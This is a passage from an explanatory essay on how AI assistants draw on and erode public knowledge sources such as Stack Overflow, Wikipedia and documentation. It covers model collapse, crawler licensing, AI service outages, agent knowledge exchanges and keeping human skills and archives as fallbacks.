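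If assistants still worked this way, the decline of forums would partly correct itself. Assistants would do badly on new topics, some people would go back to asking each other in public, and later assistants could learn from the answers. This correction weakens as assistants get better at managing without public writing.

### Learning about a library released after training

Suppose a software library comes out in March and an assistant's training data ends in January. The assistant's developer can train a new version on text about the library, but that may take months and requires people to have published enough text. Companies' internal libraries are the extreme case because, as *To See is Not to Master* (2026) points out, public examples of how to use them are rare. Until the developer retrains it, the assistant can search the web, read the library's documentation and source code, or write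 small programs to test the library.

Assistants now look things up much more than they used to. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) describes a test in which successive OpenAI models answered 90 questions that a buyer might ask about 30 businesses, with optional web tools. GPT-4.1 drew about half of each answer from its training, and GPT-5.6 only 14%. This makes old text less important, but somebody still has to publish the pages that assistants find. Questions about businesses are also a favourable case, because companies want buyers to find their prices.

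Knowledge from training still helps. The 11 models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) scored lower on search questions that left them less able to rely on what they already knew. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Pro could fix crashes in the Linux kernel. The model did better on bugs that developers had fixed before its training data ended, with an advantage of 6.85% in resolving the crash and 22.73% in writing almost the same patch as the developers. It probably remembered some of the patches, but when it couldn't, its ability to stop the crash fell much less than its ability to match the developers' patch.

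Coding agents can make up for a shortage of examples by running code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents 80 small problems in each of four deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and the weakest agent solved 11.3%. The best agents often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code, then ran the result and corrected the Python. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems this way, but only 29 when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

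These languages are obscure, but descriptions of them have been on the web for years, so the agents lacked practice material more than rules. They could also test each attempt within seconds. A fault that appears only on one model of phone, or after a week of heavy traffic, is much harder for an agent to reproduce, and people used to report many such faults on forums.

People still want public answers about new technology. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) examined the extremes among Stack Exchange questions from July 2024 to July 2025. Questions that were widely viewed and hard for a language model to predict tended to concern emerging tools. One was about LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, failing to resume a task when the server ran more than one worker process. Questions on familiar topics such as sorting were easy to predict and drew few views. The model, Pythia 6.9B,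 is small and old, so the result is better evidence about what readers want than about what is difficult for current assistants.

### How much documentation helps

Documentation helped older models a lot. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved models' performance on four less common Python libraries by 83% to 220%, and that its example code helped most. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 270 library functions that were new, changed or withdrawn. Even with the full documentation, about a third of the models' code failed to run.

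In more recent tests, strong agents reached very high scores with documentation. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports March 2026 results on 21 tasks using Next.js, a framework for building websites, with and without an AGENTS.md file. The makers of Next.js chose the tasks and ran the tests. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) compares agents that could read a program's source code with agents that couldn't.

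| Test | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Ashik and colleagues: code that ran | 42.55% with a short note on the change | 66.36% with full documentation |
| Next.js: tasks completed, Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% with AGENTS.md |
| Next.js: tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% with AGENTS.md |
| Arman and Molybog: tests passed, source code hidden | 8% | 71% with a written description |

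GPT-5.4's gain was two tasks out of 21. When Arman and Molybog's agents could read the source code, as coding agents normally can, the description added nothing measurable. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Code-QA-Bench*, where four recent models answered questions about ten Python projects. On a scale from 0 to 1, access to the code raised the average score by 0.23 over answering from memory. Documentation added less than 0.01 on questions that the code could answer, and 0.071 on questions written to require documentation.

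Code can't supply the reason behind a rule, or a rule that the programmer forgot to implement, so someone has to write these down. In one of Arman and Molybog's examples, a program decides who may open a file by applying the first rule that matches. Its designers intended rules to have priorities, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority, but only the program's written description mentioned this. Without the description, a weak model failed all three attempts to add a feature that respected the intended rule. With it, the model succeeded in all three.

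Assistants can probably cope with the decline of tutorials and forums for open-source software, because they can read the code. They depend more on written material for commercial software, whose makers keep the code secret. Those companies have good reasons to keep publishing documentation, and some open-source projects are going further. Next.js now includes its documentation in the software package, with a notice warning agents that their training data may be out of date. How the documentation reaches the agent also matters. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents succeeded on every task when the AGENTS.md file contained a short index, but on at most 79% when they had to choose to open separate guides.

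Current agents seldom open traditional reference pages in the projects they work on. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports that in 557 real coding sessions, API references, which list a library's functions, made up 1.3% of agents' interactions with documentation. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes made up 60.5%. The study could not measure agents' use of websites or code comments, so it understates how much they use human writing.

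Agents can also use libraries that people have never discussed. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, asked agents to write 15 libraries, then had other agents use them without internet access. On a score that combines correctness and brevity, programs using Claude Opus 5.5's libraries got 48.9, against 46.6 for programs using the established human-written ones. But the agents often rewrote functions that the library already contained. In 11 of the 15 cases, the new library also copied the basic design of the established one, so it was not entirely unfamiliar.

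### Machine-written text in the sources

The web that assistants search and train on now contains a lot of text written by other assistants. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in the AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on American government and university sites. The most heavily linked sites also had a lower share than the least linked, at 11.6% compared with 27.5%.

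The 24% overstates how much human knowledge has been lost, because a page that AI has edited may still contain a person's own observations. Knowledge commons appear to contain less AI text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI may have written over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles.

Many other Stack Exchange sites followed Stack Overflow in announcing rules against AI-written answers. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) looked for traces of AI in 3.8 million answers on 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow because it would have dominated the results. It counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023 to March 2024, these words appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. Among 1,000 comparison lists of equally common ordinary words,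 the largest rise was about 7%.

Before ChatGPT, about 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the 56 words, so a 14% rise means less than one extra answer in a hundred. The rise is a sign of AI use, but it doesn't directly give the share of machine-written answers, because people also pick up words from what they read.

The words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the most edited third. This difference mostly followed how often authors revised their own answers, and editing by others added little, so it is weak evidence that careful editors kept AI text out. Authors who keep improving their answers may have had less use for a chatbot. The largest rises were on small sites for particular products, such as the online shop software Magento, where assistants probably have few other sources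 to learn from.

### Training on text that models wrote

Repeatedly training models on machine-written text can damage them, an effect researchers call *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), the models gradually forget the original data, and their output becomes uniform and often meaningless.

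Rare material disappears first. Suppose a topic comes up in one text in 100, and a model writes 100 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the topic is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If none does, the successor never learns about the topic and can't pass it on. Even if the topic survives this round, it runs a similar risk in the next.

This result applies to models that learn only from other models. AI companies still have the human text they collected before 2022, and adding human text in every round brings rare topics back. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested this on medical data, using training mixtures that were 25%, 50% and 75% real. Producing more synthetic data did not prevent the damage. Filtering the synthetic data for quality gave better results than mixing it in unfiltered, even when only a quarter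 of the data was real.

Companies can also try to remove machine-written text before training. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for how well this works when the detector is imperfect. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly discards 5% of the human pages. That leaves 722 human pages and 48 machine-written ones, so the machine-written share falls from 24% to about 6%. If the detector catches only half of the machine-written pages, the share falls to about 14%.

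For some material, checking whether a text is correct is better than asking who wrote it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses a simplified statistical model to work out when training on checked synthetic data improves a model instead of degrading it, which depends partly on how biased the checker is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data worked substantially better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than a full human-written dataset. Checking is most useful for mathematics and programming, where a computer can do it.

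Model collapse therefore looks manageable for a company that keeps its old data and filters the new. But filtering can't supply facts that nobody has written down. If no one publishes the workaround for a fault that appeared last month, even perfectly filtered training data won't contain it.

### Private substitutes for public writing

However, the assistant's own users may have described the workaround. Someone asking about a fault typically pastes in the error message, tries a suggestion, reports that it didn't work, then tries another. Consumer chatbot companies often reserve the right to train on such conversations unless the user opts out, while business contracts commonly forbid it. The company can learn from thousands of these exchanges, but the next person with the same fault can't look them up. Rival companies can't read them either, so an assistant with many users gains an advantage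 much like the one Google got from its click records.

Chat logs are less reliable than a good forum thread because many users leave without reporting whether the answer worked. A few logs are public. Gao and Chen's study used SWE-chat, an open collection of 5,850 coding-session transcripts that developers contributed, but it is a small fraction of what the companies hold.

AI companies also pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write examples and mark models' answers. Expert writing can still supply a lot that models lack. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 specialist tasks with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Skills curated by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, probably because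 the models' training data already included far more text about software.

Anyone can read answers posted on a public forum, whereas a company that pays for training examples normally keeps them private. A specialist who once would have answered strangers' questions for free may now be paid to answer the same questions privately. This is fair to the specialist, and the answers may be better, but people without access to the company's assistant get nothing from them. Companies also have the most reason to buy expertise in subjects with many paying customers, so a little-used software library may attract neither volunteers nor paid experts.

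Agents can produce some of this material themselves. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents that wrote their own skills before starting did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with no skills, partly because the agents confidently wrote wrong instructions. But in *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents test their skills, study the failures and revise them, with a separate agent reviewing each change. This raised the success rate to 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated skills. Agents can also pass on what they work out. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems on its own, 12 with written advice based on a stronger agent's work, and 64 with helper code based on that work.

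Tao and colleagues' method needs an automatic test to show whether a revision helped. *DoGBench* (2026) found no clear drop in quality when agents documented changes newer than their training data. Four agents averaged quality scores between 27 and 44 on these changes, 0.3 to 3.7 points lower than on earlier ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

What agents write can be public. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in community collections, although some may be near-copies. People can read these files too, so part of the knowledge that forums used to hold may be moving there. But outsiders can't read an agent's notes inside one company's project, just as they can't read a chat log.

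The private sources could keep assistants good for a long time while forums stay empty. Users might return to the forums if their assistants got worse, but they would have no reason to while the answers stayed accurate. People who can't or won't use an assistant would find fewer and fewer answers about anything recent. An assistant's users would also be at risk, since the company could raise its price, withdraw from their country or close, and they couldn't take its accumulated conversations elsewhere. Competition between assistants limits this risk, as do open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. But people who download a model don't get the conversations it was trained on.

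## Ways of keeping alternatives usable

Most of the alternatives people have lost were not worth keeping. Few households miss the residential phone book. Maintaining an old method takes money, and teaching it takes time from something else. Students who had to master a card catalogue, for example, would have less time for their essays. The developer Vincent Schmalbach told ITPro that if Stack Overflow went away tomorrow, "I wouldn't even notice it". He now reads the AI Overview, and if he clicks through to a website, it is usually GitHub Issues, where a package's own developers discuss faults.

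This objection is right about most cases, but people need a fallback only when the tool fails, so the fact that they haven't noticed a problem is weak evidence about the fallback.

### When a fallback is worth paying for

Whether to pay for a fallback depends on four things:

- how often the tool is likely to fail, and for how long
- what each day of failure costs people who have no alternative
- how long the alternative would take to rebuild
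- whether the tool itself draws on the alternative

The first three factors give a rough estimate of the average yearly loss from giving up an alternative. It is the chance that the main system fails that year, times the loss per day, times the number of days people have neither the main system nor the alternative. That period lasts as long as the failure or the time needed to rebuild the alternative, whichever is shorter.

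The longer an alternative would take to rebuild, the stronger the case for keeping it. Suppose a tool has a 1 in 20 chance each year of failing for 100 days, at a cost of 1 million a day. If people could rebuild the alternative in 10 days, giving it up would cost an average of 0.05 × 10 × 1 million = 500,000 a year. If rebuilding took five years, it would cost 0.05 × 100 × 1 million = 5 million a year. An alternative that costs 2 million a year to run is therefore worth keeping only if rebuilding takes five years. The US Navy could safely drop celestial navigation for a while because it could be rebuilt quickly, but Britain could not do the same with eLoran because rebuilding it would take longer.

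The sum leaves out the last item on the list, which matters even if the tool never fails. A tool that learns from the alternative may get worse when the alternative disappears.

The American VOR radio beacons narrowly pass this test. GPS interference is rarer over the United States than near war zones, and it mainly affects private pilots caught in cloud. GPS doesn't depend on the beacons. Replacing the ageing network would cost about $1 billion, or $33 million a year over a 30-year life, before maintenance. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the beacons would have to prevent two or three deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of disruption, to justify the expense. That is a lot to expect in a normal year. But the beacons would take many years to rebuild, which favours keeping a smaller network, and the FAA now has one.

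Stack Overflow's archive costs little to keep and is worth keeping. The community that answers new questions is harder to justify. An hour without an assistant is a nuisance, and even a longer loss may do little harm at first. Bonabi and colleagues report that Kreitmeir and Raschky's short study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found that less experienced developers did more and better work without it. But the community could take years to rebuild, since Stack Overflow took about six years to grow to its peak, with help from search traffic that a new forum couldn't count on now.

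Stack Overflow's co-founder, Jeff Atwood, argues in the Coding Horror post *Thank You For Being a Friend* that language models could hardly code at all without the answers people wrote on the site, and that AI companies will regret it if they hollow out such communities. His claim about coding was probably close to true of the early models, but current agents need the forum much less.

### When AI services fail

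AI services fail fairly often, but usually not for long. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the twelve months to early September 2026, averaging an hour each and totalling about 22.5 hours, or a quarter of 1% of the year. Notebookcheck reports a higher recent rate, with roughly 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude in 90 days. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*, reports another limited ChatGPT disruption on 1 December.

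On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual, although single outages are common. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

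Switching to another assistant is the obvious fallback, and it depends on the services failing independently. If Notebookcheck's figures described unrelated failures, ChatGPT and Claude would both be down for about

8 × 13 / 2,160 = 0.05 hours

in 90 days, or three minutes. One bad morning doesn't prove a link, but the overlap on 3 September was about thirty times longer than that. The services also share suppliers. A failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025.

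IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that users turned to Claude, Gemini and Copilot during another ChatGPT outage. On 3 September, two of the most popular substitutes were failing too, and some Gemini users reported problems. Reports of ChatGPT faults in the United States peaked at more than 35,000.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) describes what happened when ten heavy users of language models in South Korea were asked to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Participants asked other people for help, although many worried about being a burden, and two found the human help better. They went back to web search and found choosing keywords surprisingly tiring. They also sent emails in imperfect English and postponed or dropped some tasks.

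They also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. One participant, a junior developer, realised that he couldn't catch bugs.

All but one of the ten participants were in their twenties, and the researchers had picked them partly for their dependence on the assistants. Everyone knew when the assistants would return, so it was easy to put work off, which it would not be in a failure of unknown length. Still, they mostly fell back on other people and ordinary web search, which had survived because others were still using them.

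### Charging for what assistants read

The makers of AI assistants could help pay for the sources their assistants draw on. Reddit agreed in early 2024 to license its posts to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and to OpenAI soon afterwards. In 2024 it earned about $115 million, or 9% of its revenue, from business other than advertising, most of it from such deals. Reddit has also sued Anthropic and Perplexity, accusing them of taking posts without a licence.

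Stack Overflow has data partnerships with Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft. In a post on "knowledge as a service", Stack Overflow (2024) promised to put some of the proceeds back into the communities that write the answers. The deals may have helped the company, but they didn't revive the forum. They also angered the site's unpaid contributors, some of whom deleted or defaced their own answers when the company announced the OpenAI deal in May 2024. In *Productivity gain, community strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) treat this vandalism and the moderators' strike as signs of a fractured community.

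Anyone, including a company, may copy and reuse Wikipedia's text for free, so Wikimedia Enterprise sells a fast, reliable feed of the articles instead. The feed also reduces crawling of Wikipedia's servers. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers too. The service earned about $3.4 million in 2023–24, under 2% of the Foundation's revenue.

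Small sites have nobody to negotiate with OpenAI on their behalf, so some block crawlers instead. They traditionally do this by listing unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that within a year websites had put about 5% of the text in one large training collection off limits, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

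Cloudflare can enforce a site's refusal to be crawled because it sits between the site and the crawler. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, and started a trial of "pay per crawl", in which a site sets a price and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay.

The right price per fetch depends on how often the crawler returns. The houseplant site imagined earlier lost $800 a month when assistants used its pages for 200,000 answers. If assistants fetched a page for every answer, a charge of 0.4 cents per fetch would replace that income. If they saved each page and used it for 100 answers, the site would have to charge 40 cents, and they would probably use a free page instead.

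Blocking AI crawlers also has drawbacks for the site. In 2025, a publisher that wanted to keep its text out of AI Overviews also had to give up the extract under its ordinary search link. Assistants also never mention a forum they never read. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, has chosen to make forums easier for agents to read because, it argues, agents increasingly read on someone else's behalf. In one of the first replies to its announcement, someone asked why a forum owner should let AI crawlers flood the server.

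### Links, and an exchange for agents

Assistants can give something back to their sources by naming and linking to them. Stack Overflow did this in its assistant after its surveys showed that developers' trust in AI was falling as their use of it grew. According to ZenML's *Building AI Products at Stack Overflow*, users wanted to know which parts of an answer came from the community and which from the model, so a general list of sources wasn't enough.

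A citation lets the reader check an AI assistant's answer, but it brings the source few visitors. Cloudflare reported in mid-2025 that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched about 1,700. OpenAI's figure is somewhat too high, because visits from a phone app often don't show where they came from, but the gap is too large for this to explain.

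In June 2026 Stack Overflow tried a different approach, an exchange where coding agents share what they have learned. Stack Overflow (2026) describes the steps:

1. An agent searches the exchange before it starts working on a problem.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, and its instructions tell it to show the draft to the person in charge before publishing.
3. Other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked and what they had to change.
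4. These reports build up around the post, so later users can see where the solution holds.

Each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, and its record is tied to that person's reputation. Agents earn reputation for checking solutions, not for posting them. The company hopes AI developers will want the reports too, since they record real failures and how people fixed them.

The exchange addresses a real gap, because what agents work out in private projects usually stays there. Agents seem to use it mostly for reusable designs and short notes on what they have learned, rather than for questions and answers, according to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people eventually registered agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, helped by a ChatGPT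 plugin. Even the higher rate may be low, and a registered agent doesn't necessarily contribute anything.

Checking by agents may also be weaker than it looks. If most of them run on the same two or three models, they may share a mistake and confirm it for each other. Stack Overflow's existing community is also unenthusiastic about the platform. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (goncalovelosa, 2026) reports that the announcement stood at minus 48 votes on the site's discussion forum.

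Mozilla has an open-source rival called cq. According to InfoQ (2026), it lets agents share knowledge on one machine, within an organisation or in a public commons. Users of the first version had to store everything locally or run their own server, but *cq exchange* now provides a shared one. Because the code is open, people have some protection if the host shuts down, which they wouldn't have with a single company's exchange.

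### Passing hard questions to a forum

Neither exchange gives people on a forum much to do. *From Competition to Collaboration* proposes that AI companies send forums the questions their models can't answer. Volunteers would get interesting problems, the forum would get readers, and the company would get expert answers to learn from. The proposal builds on evidence, including *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025), that people already ask harder questions on Stack Overflow than they used to.

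This scheme involves no payment. The paper argues that payment would make volunteers feel others were profiting from their work, and could make the forum accountable to its sponsor. This concern is reasonable, given the reaction to Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI, but Stack Overflow already takes money from AI companies, and volunteers may object just as much to working for those companies for free.

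A company gains most from questions its model handles badly, however obscure, while a forum wants questions that many people will read. The paper measured difficulty for the model by *perplexity*, which is how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, and appeal to readers by page views. Across five Stack Exchange sites and three small open models, the average correlation between the two was −0.064, so a question's difficulty for the model was almost unrelated to its appeal to readers.

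Neither side wants to reveal everything, either. A company would rather not publish its model's weaknesses, and a forum has its own rules about what to accept. The paper therefore simulates a year in which the company sends the forum up to 100 questions each week and the forum publishes at most 50, choosing those it predicts will be popular. The table shows each side's benefit as a share of the most it could get if both shared everything.

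| How the company chooses | Benefit to the company | Benefit to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| The questions that puzzle its model most | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Puzzling questions the forum is likely to accept | 51–63% | 59–70% |

The last method works by learning from the forum's past decisions. It is better for both sides because a question that the forum rejects is no use to the company.

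The simulation doesn't test the hardest part, which is whether anyone would answer. It used questions that people had posted on the forum and counted their actual views, whereas a company would be passing on questions from private chats, often after removing names and code. Perplexity is also a rough measure of learning value, since a badly written question can have high perplexity too. A trial on one willing Stack Exchange site would be more informative than a larger simulation.

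### Practising without the tool

People also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves, because an open forum doesn't help someone who has lost them. Airlines have faced the loss of such skills for decades, because autopilots fly most of each trip. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) found more decline in hand-flying when they tested 126 pilots. Long-haul crews, who land far less often, flew a manual approach less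 precisely than short-haul crews, and recent practice mattered more than the time since flight school.

Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of people who had stopped practising a skill and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Losses were larger on mental tasks than on physical ones.

The amount of practice needed depends on the skill, but short, frequent sessions seem to work better than long, rare ones. In a trial by Anderson and colleagues (2019), hospital staff practised resuscitation every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the three-month, six-month and yearly groups respectively. Only 26 people in the monthly group finished the trial, and they may have been the keenest, so the true advantage may be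 smaller. Resuscitation is also a short physical routine, so monthly sessions may not maintain a programmer's skills equally well.

The pilots' results suggest that programmers should use unaided sessions to practise finding the cause of a fault rather than remembering commands, which anyone can look up. Such sessions need not reduce output much. If a coding assistant raises output by 26%, the low end of the estimates for early assistants, working unaided for four hours of a 160-hour month would reduce output by about 0.5%. With an agent that triples output, the reduction would be about 1.7%. A team could run the session as an outage rehearsal, similar to the test Ticong recommends, in which firms temporarily remove their main model to see whether the backup works.

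A voluntary habit is easy to drop when work is busy, and rules are easy to evade. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, some programmers used AI despite instructions not to. Schools have an advantage because a supervised test without an assistant gives pupils a reason to practise unaided beforehand. People who never learned a skill need teaching before practice is any use. One of Oh and colleagues' participants had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't much want to learn, and an occasional afternoon without it wouldn't help someone in that position.

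### Copies that anyone can keep

The easiest way to protect a source is to copy it while it is still online. The Internet Archive, a charity in San Francisco, had saved a trillion web pages by October 2025. But people rely on it as the main copy of much of the old web, and it can fail too. Attackers forced it offline for several days in October 2024.

Efforts to block AI crawlers have also made archiving harder. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit's posts from the archive's copies. This protects the value of Reddit's data licences, but future readers lose a record of discussions that no other public archive is likely to hold in full.

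Complete downloads of a site, like Stack Overflow's data dump, are safer than a web archive because anyone can keep a copy and start a replacement site from it. Wikipedia also publishes complete downloads regularly. Since mid-2024 Stack Overflow has asked people to log in and agree not to train AI models on its data dump, but the licence on the answers still allows people to copy and republish them.

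An offline copy of reference material goes out of date, so it is more useful for mathematics than for software that changes every month. People also have to download it before they lose access. The free program Kiwix lets people read English Wikipedia, including pictures, without an internet connection. The file is roughly 100 gigabytes, so it takes hours to download, but it fits on a cheap memory card.
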